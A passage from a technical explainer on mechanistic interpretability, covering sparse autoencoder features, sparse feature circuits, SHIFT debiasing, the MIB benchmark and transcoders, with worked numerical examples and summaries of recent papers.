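The chains raise a more general worry, that features might describe patterns in the training text and reveal little about the model. Even an untrained network turns the same token into the same vector every time, and an SAE could learn that regularity. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical markup, and the researchers couldn't find convincing interpretations for them. They concluded that training adds structure beyond what is already in the text.

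Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later got a more troubling result with larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the Pythia family of open language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and they scored how well the descriptions picked out the tokens that activated each feature. Random models scored clearly lower at the smallest sizes, in line with the one-layer result, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters the scores overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

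The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The random Pythia models also produced mostly single-token features, for words like "trainers" and "papers". These are easy to describe, so they score highly even though the network has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens while still fitting their descriptions. The spread stayed low in the random models. Heap and colleagues say that a high average score doesn't prove SAEs learn anything extra from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra.

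Their result is a good reason to distrust automatic scores based only on inputs. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the Arabic feature's label, which also fits the feature's logit weights and the ablation results. A network with random weights makes useless predictions, so there is no reason to expect a feature in it to promote the tokens that fit its label.

Evidence about a feature's effects can also be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but made part of the SAE random. An SAE with near-random directions scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, against 0.72 for a normal SAE. SAEs with completely fixed random directions did worse, at 0.57 to 0.62. The test swaps feature strengths between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people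 speak French. It learns which of tens of thousands of features to swap, so a set of features can succeed together even if none of them has a clear meaning. Ablating one feature and checking the result against its label is a more specific test. Korznikov and colleagues regard their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

Other replies have looked for tests that a random network or a random SAE would fail. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) again found high description scores for features from a randomly initialised GPT-2, but those features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from another starting point. This supports using twins as evidence, and Bricken and colleagues applied a stricter version of the test by retraining the language model as well. For vision models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept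 Annotations* (2026) reports that scores based on matching features to human-labelled concepts drop sharply for untrained SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, recommends running every analysis on a randomised network as well, and describes this as a low bar.

In deeper models, many features act mainly on later layers and affect the logits only indirectly, so researchers also need other ways to measure what a feature does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) infer features' roles from the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and check these inferences by ablation. They find that features are most involved with attention in the middle layers. They also object to the common assumption that every feature has a meaning readable from the text that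 activates it, since some features may be better described by their role in the computation.

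## Which features drive a behaviour

In a model with many layers, the surest way to measure a feature's effect on an answer is to change its strength and run the rest of the model again. That takes one run per feature, and there are far too many features to test this way. The public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, have 16,384 features each for the attention, MLP and residual stream of every layer, or about 1.3 million at every token position. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead estimated all the effects together and kept only the features with the largest effects. They used the method on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model for which they trained their own SAEs.

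### Estimating every effect at once

The method starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt). The behaviour of interest is the choice between "is" and "are", so the measure is

m = log P(are) − log P(is).

This equals the difference between the two logits, because the term that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both tokens and cancels. The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in m when researchers run the clean prompt but set the feature to the strength it has on the patch prompt:

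IE = m(clean prompt, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean prompt)

A feature that is equally strong on both prompts gets an effect of exactly zero. The pairing therefore removes most features unrelated to number, but it can also hide some that the behaviour depends on. Many candidates still remain. In a test with SAEs on the residual stream, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counted 10,700 to 31,100 features per example whose strength differed between the two prompts.

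The quick estimate, called attribution patching, multiplies the slope of m at the clean strength by the size of the change:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Researchers run the model once on each prompt to get each feature's strength. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes slopes during training, then gives the slope for every feature. The estimate is exact if m changes at a constant rate between the two strengths, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

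Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two features matter. One has strength s and responds to singular nouns, the other has strength p and responds to plural nouns, and

m = ReLU(p − 1) − 0.5s.

On "The teacher", s is 3 and p is 0, so m is −1.5 and the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". On "The teachers", s is 0 and p is 4, so m is 3 and "are" gets the higher probability.

| Feature | Clean strength | Patch strength | True effect | Slope at clean strength | Quick estimate | Integrated gradients |
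|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Plural noun | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |

The quick estimate is right for the singular feature but misses the plural one, which has the larger effect. The ReLU is off at p = 0, so the slope there is zero. Integrated gradients, the better method, averages the slope over several points between the two strengths. Marks and colleagues used ten points, which here are 4, 3.6, 3.2 and so on down to 0.4. The slope is 1 at the eight points above the threshold and 0 at the other two, so the average is 0.8. Multiplying that by the change in strength, 4, gives 3.2, close to the true effect of 3.

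Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. The quick estimate was mostly accurate but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it throughout. It takes more computation because it needs ten slopes instead of one and can't handle a feature and the features that depend on it in the same pass.

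### From scores to a circuit

Marks and colleagues then average each feature's score over many prompt pairs and keep the features whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. When all the sentences follow one template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. For varied text, they sum each feature's effects over all positions, so it counts as one node. If there is no natural second prompt, they set features to zero instead of to a patch strength.

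Edges get scores in a similar way. The score of an edge from feature u to a later feature d estimates how much of u's effect on m passes directly to d, with everything in between fixed at its clean value. It is the product of three numbers: the change in u between the prompts, the slope of d with respect to u, and the slope of m with respect to d. If u rises by 3, d rises by 2 for every unit of u, and m rises by 0.5 for every unit of d, the edge scores 3. The method removes edges that score below a second threshold.

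SAEs don't rebuild a layer's activity exactly. In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues report that the missing part accounts for 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M. They add this remainder back so that the model computes exactly what it did before, and they treat it as another node that can have a score and edges. These error nodes show where the features miss part of the activity, but nobody can interpret them because each is a whole vector that may contain any number of unidentified properties.

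### Faithfulness and completeness

A set of high-scoring nodes may still be a poor explanation, because each score describes one change made alone. Two further measures test the set as a whole. Let m(M) be the average of m for the full model M, m(C) the average when every node outside the circuit C is fixed at its mean value over the dataset, and m(∅) the average when all nodes are fixed that way. Then

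faithfulness of C = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with no information about the particular sentence. Completeness uses the same formula for everything except the circuit, written M∖C:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The ideal completeness score is 0, despite the name, because if a circuit is complete, the rest of the model can't do the task. For example, if m is 3 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 2 for the circuit and 0.75 for the rest of the model, then faithfulness is (2 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.6 and completeness is (0.75 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.1.

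### Agreement between subject and verb

Marks and colleagues ran these tests on four kinds of sentence, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Sentence type | Example | Verb choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
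| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

The last two types are harder because another noun comes between the subject and its verb. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "the athlete that the managers like do".

On sentences held back from the search, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's preference for the right verb, and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. When the researchers repeated the search with neurons, they needed around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of that preference. In the completeness test, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the behaviour, even with all the error nodes left in place, but it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. These scores leave out the first third of each circuit, where features mostly respond to particular words that the test sentences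 may not contain.

The comparison favours the features in two ways. First, a circuit of 100 nodes can include error nodes, and one error node may carry as much information as hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also plotted circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP layers did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely reduced the best score a circuit could reach. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a follow-up on agreement across a relative clause in Gemma 2 2B, likewise found that ablating the residual error nodes destroyed the model's performance. Second, "neuron" here means any single entry of a layer's vector, including entries of the residual stream, which are less likely to be meaningful. A 2026 rerun with MLP neurons alone needed only about a hundred of them.

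Machine learning researchers found features easier to interpret than neurons when they rated units from Pythia-70M for interpretability on a scale of 0 to 100. The 30 features with the most influence on subject-verb agreement across a relative clause averaged 62, compared with 53 for random features and 30 for the most influential neurons.

### How the subject's number gets past the clause

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, so that the circuits would be small enough to label by hand. These circuits show two routes the models use to choose between "has" and "have" after "The girl that the teacher sees" or "The girls that the teacher sees".

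Both routes begin at the subject, where features detect whether the noun is singular or plural. On the first route, these features feed into others that promote matching verb forms in general. On the second, features that detect the start or end of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help carry the information forward. Attention brings the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where further features promote the right verb form.

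Gemma also has features that track whether the noun at the head of a phrase is singular or plural. One of these fires on the words of a plural noun phrase but turns off during a singular phrase nested inside it. In "the girls that the teacher sees", such a feature would be active on "the girls", off on "the teacher", and active again at the end of the clause. The feature promotes plural verbs wherever it is active, most strongly on the phrase's last token.

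Pythia and Gemma each handle the two kinds of interruption in nearly the same way, with the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases sharing over 85% of their features. Features make this kind of finding possible because researchers can recognise the same feature in two circuits and know what it detects. The circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a clause overlap less with these two, as one would expect if the model does not have to carry the subject's number past an interruption.

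Both labelled circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning they reproduce about a fifth of the model's preference. The circuits that reproduce most of it are larger than the ones the researchers explained. The two routes are probably real, but other routes may contribute as much or more.

Better searches might narrow this gap. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* replaces the threshold with a learned mask that switches features on or off together and is trained to preserve the behaviour with as few features as possible. On tasks including subject-verb agreement, this produced smaller circuits than earlier methods and recovered more of the logit difference. The researchers also used what they learned about the model's algorithms to write inputs on which the full model failed in predictable ways. These failures are stronger evidence than a faithfulness score. *Scalable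 Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) argues that SAE dictionaries are too large for intervention-based methods to be practical, and fits a sparse regression to the features instead.

### Deleting features that a classifier should not use

If researchers know which features drive a decision, they can remove the ones that shouldn't. In SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method from Marks and colleagues, a person reads through the features in a classifier's circuit, and the researchers ablate those the person judges irrelevant to the task.

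They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. The task was to tell professors from nurses, but in the training set every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier could therefore get every training example right by using gender alone. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifiers were linear and were trained on the models' residual streams, averaged over each biography. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia classifier's circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma classifier's. For example, they rejected a feature that fires on words associated with women in women's biographies and promotes "husband" and "née", but kept one that fires on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). They then set the rejected features to zero and, as an optional last step,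 retrained the linear classifier on the same biased data.

| Method | Pythia: accuracy | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Ablating random features | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Classifying by similarity to 20 job-related words | 83.3% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
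| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Ablating the features most tied to gender | 88.5% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 56.7% |
| Ablating the neurons most tied to gender | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The "worst group" is whichever of the four groups the classifier got wrong most often. After SHIFT and retraining, both classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data, though neither had seen labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Their predictions matched the person's gender only 52% of the time, close to chance, down from 87% for Pythia and 82% for Gemma. For Gemma, the researchers chose the layer whose original classifier generalised worst, so the improvement is larger than a typical layer would give.

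SHIFT requires a person to judge whether each unit is relevant, which they can't do without knowing what the unit represents. The researchers planned to try it with neurons as well but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron, for example, fires at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any token in a sentence with capital letters or numbers. It might help identify gender, profession, or both.

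Better judgement about which units to remove would not have solved the problem. For the two rows on units tied to gender, the researchers used the balanced data to pick the most influential units automatically, without having to interpret them. Ablating the neurons chosen this way still did much worse than ablating features, and on Gemma it did worse than leaving the classifier alone. The neurons that carried information about gender also helped tell the professions apart, so ablating them also removed information the classifier needed.

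*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reran the Pythia experiment and argues that the dataset makes this success look more impressive than it is. Ten of the 55 rejected features belong to the SAE on the embedding, which comes before the model's first layer. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, against 88.5% for all 55. An even simpler method, which used no SAE, was to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then train a classifier on Pythia's early activity. This gave 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group.

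So SHIFT may have worked here mainly as an indirect way of deleting words. Its advantage over deleting them directly is that the person doesn't have to know beforehand that gender is the problem. But Bias in Bios can't show whether SHIFT would work for a property that no particular words reveal, such as whether an answer is honest or just flattering. The critique doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and it cites promising results on more complex datasets, though it describes those as still fairly toy settings.

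### Circuits for behaviours found by clustering

In these experiments people chose the behaviour first, but Marks and colleagues also automated that step for Pythia-70M. From The Pile, a large collection of text, they selected tokens that the model predicted correctly and with confidence. They left out cases where the same pair of tokens had already appeared earlier in the text, since the model could copy those.

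They then described each remaining prediction by a vector based on the model's internal state and grouped similar vectors into clusters. They tried several kinds of vector, including feature strengths, estimated feature effects, and the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights. For each cluster they computed a circuit, setting features to zero to measure their effect on m = −log P(next token). This produced thousands of circuits without anyone specifying a behaviour.

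Two clusters each looked like a single behaviour until the researchers examined their circuits. The first contains sequences that count upwards, such as a list of instructions that has reached "Step 4". Its circuit combines general features, which promote the successor of many numbers and letters, with narrow ones, such as a feature that recognises a "3" that followed the same word earlier in the text. Together they allow the model to continue "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3, Chapter" with "4". In the second cluster, the model predicts "to" before a verb. It uses one mechanism after words that "to" can follow directly ("They were excited to") and another after the object of a verb ("They asked us to").

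Both examples are persuasive, but they are a small selection. The circuits in the public collection have no labels, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating the clusters and circuits an open problem. Automation has made circuits easy to compute, but a person still has to interpret them.

### Benchmark results

Most papers on circuits choose their own tasks and measures, which makes methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Aaron Mueller also co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The benchmark's two parts produced quite different results for the two halves of the feature-circuit method: ranking units by estimated effect, and using SAE features as the units.

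The first part, which supports the ranking, compares ways of finding the model components and edges that matter for a task, such as choosing the right name in the "Mary and John" sentences. The components are attention heads, MLP layers and entries of their vectors, so this part does not score SAE features. The main score is the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal of 1, taken over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. On the name task in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small open model, random circuits scored 0.72, attribution patching on edges scored 0.15, and a version with integrated gradients scored 0.02. Integrated gradients did best on average across tasks and models.

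Exact patching of each edge did not always find a better circuit. It had the best score on GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored 0.49 on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because the method is so slow that they had to use fewer examples. They also point out that exact patching, like attribution, tests edges one at a time, and the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

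The second part is less favourable to SAEs. It tests whether a set of units corresponds to a variable in a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Researchers copy the units' values from one prompt into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, copying the position from a prompt where the right answer is the fourth option into one where it is the second should make the model choose the fourth option.

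The benchmark tested this with public SAE features, with the plain entries of the residual stream, and with distributed alignment search, which learns new directions using the proposed algorithm as a guide. For the first two, a learned mask selected which features or entries to copy. The table gives the percentage of outputs that matched the prediction, averaged over layers.

| Variable and model | Learned directions | Plain entries | SAE features | Whole vector |
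|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Country of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Country of a city, Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The answer-position rows come from easy school science questions. SAE features scored below plain entries in all 16 of the benchmark's comparisons between them, although some differences were small and a few reversed in the best single layer. Later submissions to the benchmark have relied more on learned methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the big improvements in this part of the benchmark came from methods that used nonlinear functions during training. In the circuit part, combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components whose contribution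 was unstable.

These results count against the idea that an SAE's features are the variables a model computes with, at least for variables that researchers name in advance. They are weaker evidence on whether features help researchers discover those variables. The benchmark doesn't score whether a person can understand the units. Researchers also have to propose an algorithm before they can learn directions, whereas Marks and colleagues, who used SAE features, didn't have to guess that Gemma tracks the number of a noun phrase.

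### What a ranking leaves out

Even a faithful set of features, with scores on all the edges, doesn't show how the network computes one feature from another. In the invented example, the plural feature has an effect of 3, but one can't tell from this score alone that the ReLU stays off until the feature's strength passes 1, or predict what happens at a strength of 0.9 or 10.

The score of an edge also depends on the prompts, because it is calculated from slopes on them. When two SAE features lie on either side of an MLP layer, these slopes pass through thousands of neurons, many of them polysemantic, that switch on and off as the input changes. An edge from a plural-noun feature to a verb feature therefore shows that the first influences the second in these sentences, but it doesn't give a rule that holds elsewhere, unlike the weights from windows and wheels to the car neuron in InceptionV1.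 For this reason, *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, replaces SAEs with transcoders, which allow attribution from feature to feature through an MLP layer.

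## How one feature activates another

To explain how a network computes one feature from another, researchers need to measure the connection between the two. This connection is easy to measure if no other layer lies in between. The earlier feature, u, has strength fᵤ and adds fᵤ times its decoder direction dᵤ to the residual stream. The later feature, v, takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector eᵥ. The direct contribution of u to v is the part of that dot product that comes from what u added, carried along the stream without passing through any other feature, neuron or attention head.

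### Why SAE features leave a gap

In Marks and colleagues' circuits, a link between SAE features on either side of an MLP layer depends on which neurons happen to be active. Two neurons are enough to see why. With invented numbers, let a feature of strength s feed both neurons and another feature of strength t feed only the second:

first neuron = ReLU(s), second neuron = ReLU(s + t − 2).

A later feature's input is the first neuron's activation minus the second's. Suppose s is 1. If t is 0, the second neuron is off, so a small rise in s raises the later feature's input by the same amount. If t is 3, both neurons are on and their changes cancel, so a small rise in s has no effect on that input.

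*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the limits of measuring a connection on one sentence. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames is important for activating a feature after the MLP layer in that sentence. From this measurement, researchers can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames would activate it in other sentences. Averaging over many sentences gives a more general answer, but it doesn't show how much the connection mattered in any one of them.

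One response is to train the SAEs differently. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of SAEs, one on each side of an MLP layer, with an extra penalty on the slopes between their features, so that each output feature depends strongly on only a few input features. These links were much sparser in trained Pythia models than in copies with random weights, a difference that automatic scores of SAE features often fail to show. The researchers also tested the slopes by lowering an input feature's strength by 1 (the median strength was 2.5) on a given input. The slope almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of pairs. But the slopes depend on which neurons are active, so they can differ between inputs.

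### The transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues instead replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider network trained to produce the layer's output from its input using only a few active features. Ge, Zhu and colleagues also used transcoders in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). In both papers, each transcoder for GPT-2 small had 24,576 features, eight times the number of neurons in the MLP layer.

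A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE. If x is the input of the MLP layer, y the layer's output and ŷ the decoder's output, training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

An SAE is trained to reproduce its own input, whereas a transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output. The language model's weights stay fixed during training.

Ge and colleagues argue that a transcoder helps, even though it contains ReLUs just as the MLP layer does, because its ReLUs belong to the features themselves. In the original layer, a connection between two features has to pass through neurons that each represent several things and switch on and off for unrelated reasons. In a transcoder, a ReLU determines only whether a feature is active, and each feature is a node in the circuit, so the edges between nodes involve just multiplication and addition.

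### A changing part and a fixed part

The formula for a connection follows in three steps. First, feature v in a later transcoder has strength

fᵥ = ReLU(eᵥ · x′ + cᵥ),

where x′ is the residual stream when it reaches v's layer and cᵥ is v's learned constant. Second, x′ is a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. If transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, each of those layers contributes a constant plus fᵤ dᵤ for every active feature u. Third, the dot product of eᵥ with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products. The contribution of u to v is therefore

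fᵤ × (dᵤ · eᵥ).

The first factor depends on the input. The second is a virtual weight, which anyone can calculate from the trained transcoders without running the model.

For example, let u have decoder (1, 0.5, 0) and v have encoder (0.8, 0.4, −0.2). The fixed part is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.0. So u contributes 3.0 to v on an input where u has strength 3, and 1.0 where it has strength 1. Whether v becomes active also depends on the other contributions. Suppose v's constant is −2 and a second source has decoder (0, −1, 1), so its fixed part is −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6.

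| Strength of u | Strength of second source | Contribution of u | Contribution of second source | Sum with the constant | Strength of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 | −2.4 | −1.4 | 0 |

Strong activity in feature u activates feature v unless something inhibits v, and this rule is the same for every input. The weights of the car neuron in InceptionV1 provided a rule of this kind.

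The formula is slightly idealised. It treats the rescaling in layer normalisation as a constant factor, which Dunefsky and colleagues measure on the prompt. All the direct contributions to a feature share the same factor, so it affects their size but not their ranking. The sum also leaves out whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

The same calculation works for tokens. Multiplying a feature's encoder by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows how strongly each token would activate the feature directly. Dunefsky and colleagues call the resulting list a de-embedding. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

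### Connections through an attention head

Features at different positions can affect each other only through attention. Let A be the weight that a head at v's position gives to u's position, and let M be the head's fixed matrix, which turns what the head reads into what it writes. The contribution of u to v through this head is

A × fᵤ × (M dᵤ · eᵥ).

If M left u's direction unchanged and A were 0.5, the contribution in the first row of the table would fall from 3.0 to 1.5. The last factor is again fixed, and the other two depend on the input. The formula takes A as given, so it shows what information the head moved but not why the head attended to that position.

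Ge and colleagues hold attention weights fixed, which makes every edge in the model linear, and call the result a linear computation graph. They can compute all the contributions to an output in one forward and one backward pass, without approximating an MLP layer's slope. The contributions of the starting nodes, such as token embeddings, add up to the strength of the output. Researchers can therefore measure how much a circuit explains without ablating anything, which avoids the backup heads that complicated the study of the "Mary and John" sentences.

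Ge and colleagues used this method to explain a feature of GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for opening brackets supplied slightly more than 100% of the in-bracket feature's strength at "1" and "2", and 314% at "3". Shares above 100% are possible because other contributions are negative. At "3", one bracket has already closed, and a feature for closing brackets subtracts much of what the opening brackets add. On average, 84% of the opening-bracket contribution passed through a single attention head.

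They also returned to the "Mary and John" sentences and found mostly the same heads as earlier researchers. But the features passing through those heads depended on which name came first, a difference that a diagram of heads alone would not show. When "Mary" followed "and", a feature for names in that position helped the model find the answer. When "Mary" came first, the model relied instead on a feature that seemed to mark the main topic.

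Researchers can identify a fixed connection without knowing how often it matters. Ge and colleagues chose which edges to examine by looking at particular prompts, and they acknowledge that their circuits may not generalise to other inputs.

### Guessing a feature's meaning from its circuit

Researchers who already know what text activates a feature may accept any circuit that fits that knowledge and overlook others. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore chose nine random features from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each one detected without seeing any text. They could refer to prompts only by number, but they could compute circuits on those prompts and use fixed connections and de-embeddings.

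One of the nine was feature 355. On a prompt that strongly activated it, the largest contributions from the current token came from two features whose de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon. Contributions from earlier tokens led back to an opening bracket, a year, and a feature whose strongest fixed connections were to lists of Eastern European and English surnames. The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations. When they then read the text, the prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the feature's other top examples also fit this guess.

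The circuit did not include a feature for the comma before the year, although many of the citations had that comma. The researchers tested "(Leisman, 1976;" against "(Leisman 1976;" and found strengths of 12.5 and 12.1 in the original model, so the comma indeed made little difference.

In seven of the nine studies, they followed a stricter rule and used no information about which first-layer features were active. Those features mostly respond to single tokens, so a list of the active ones can reveal much of the hidden prompt.

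They judged five of their nine guesses successful, two mostly successful and two failures. One success was the guess that a feature was largely uninterpretable but sometimes fired on Cyrillic text. In one of the failures, they thought a feature was about biology as a subject of study, but it also covered chemistry, psychology and economics. Nine features from one layer are too few to estimate a success rate, but many of the guesses were specific enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes WeightLens, a later tool that automates part of this work by inferring a feature's meaning from weights alone.

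One partly successful guess also revealed an error in the transcoders. The researchers expected a feature to fire on past-tense synonyms of "catch", but it fired only on "caught", and mainly when the word was a participle. In the original model, the feature's strength was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, the strengths were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders blurred a distinction that is sharp in the original model, so no circuit built from them could fully explain the feature's behavior.

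### How GPT-2 small continues "from 1737 to 17"

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to complete the second year with a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed that the eleventh MLP layer matters for this and examined its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues later repeated the analysis with transcoders, using all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17".

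They took the features in that layer whose strength varied most between prompts and traced their inputs back through one attention head in the layer before. The strongest contributions came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers, as did the strongest fixed connections, which don't depend on the prompts. This would be very unlikely if the connections were meaningless, because only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The features that varied most fire on years in a certain range and raise the logits of the years that follow. A few such features, each covering a different range, would be enough to approximate "greater than".

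To compare features with neurons, the researchers kept only the k units that varied most and set the rest of the layer to zero. Their score was the total probability of later years minus the total probability of the same or earlier years. For k below 24, features scored higher than neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature made the score drop sharply. This feature raised the logits of all two-digit numbers about equally, and removing it restored the score, though the transcoder still didn't match the full model. Removing a harmful feature after seeing the result also weakens the comparison, but the features' advantage at small k doesn't depend on that removal.

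### Comparisons with SAEs

The simpler connections between transcoder features might not be worth having if those features were harder to understand or less accurate than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to mean much. A larger difference was that 16 of the interpretable SAE features fired on particular tokens regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features.

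They also replaced an MLP layer's output with a transcoder's or an SAE's approximation of it in three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With similar numbers of active features, transcoders harmed the model's predictions no more than SAEs did, and sometimes less. However, they had tuned the learning rate for transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have performed as well.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found that transcoders had a clearer advantage over sparse autoencoders in interpretability than in accuracy, where the results were mixed. They measured interpretability by how accurately a language model's description of a feature could be used to identify the text that activates it. They also tested a "skip" transcoder, which multiplies the input by a learned matrix and adds the result to the output.

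| Model and active features per token | Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | Description accuracy | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-160M, 32 | Increase in prediction loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | Description accuracy | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | Increase in prediction loss | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | Description accuracy | 80.5% | not tested | 84.6% |
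| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | Increase in prediction loss | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% |

On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder was less accurate than the SAE, but adding the skip connection made it more accurate than the SAE. Because the skip connection is linear, connections through it are still fixed. However, it carries information that no feature describes, so part of the gain in accuracy comes from an unexplained path.

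The method also works outside language models. In June 2026, *DifFRACT* compared transcoders with SAEs in FLUX.1 [schnell], a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image over several steps. The model handles text and image information in separate streams, and the comparison covered both streams in an early, a middle and a late block. The transcoders and SAEs differed only in their training objective. In all six cases, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs or modestly better with the same number of active features.

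These tests replaced one layer at a time, but a circuit through a whole model needs all the replacements at once. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a test of this on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Replacing all 12 MLP layers of its image network lowered its accuracy at classifying images of icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%. Work on large language models often uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers.

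### Whether the fixed part belongs to the model

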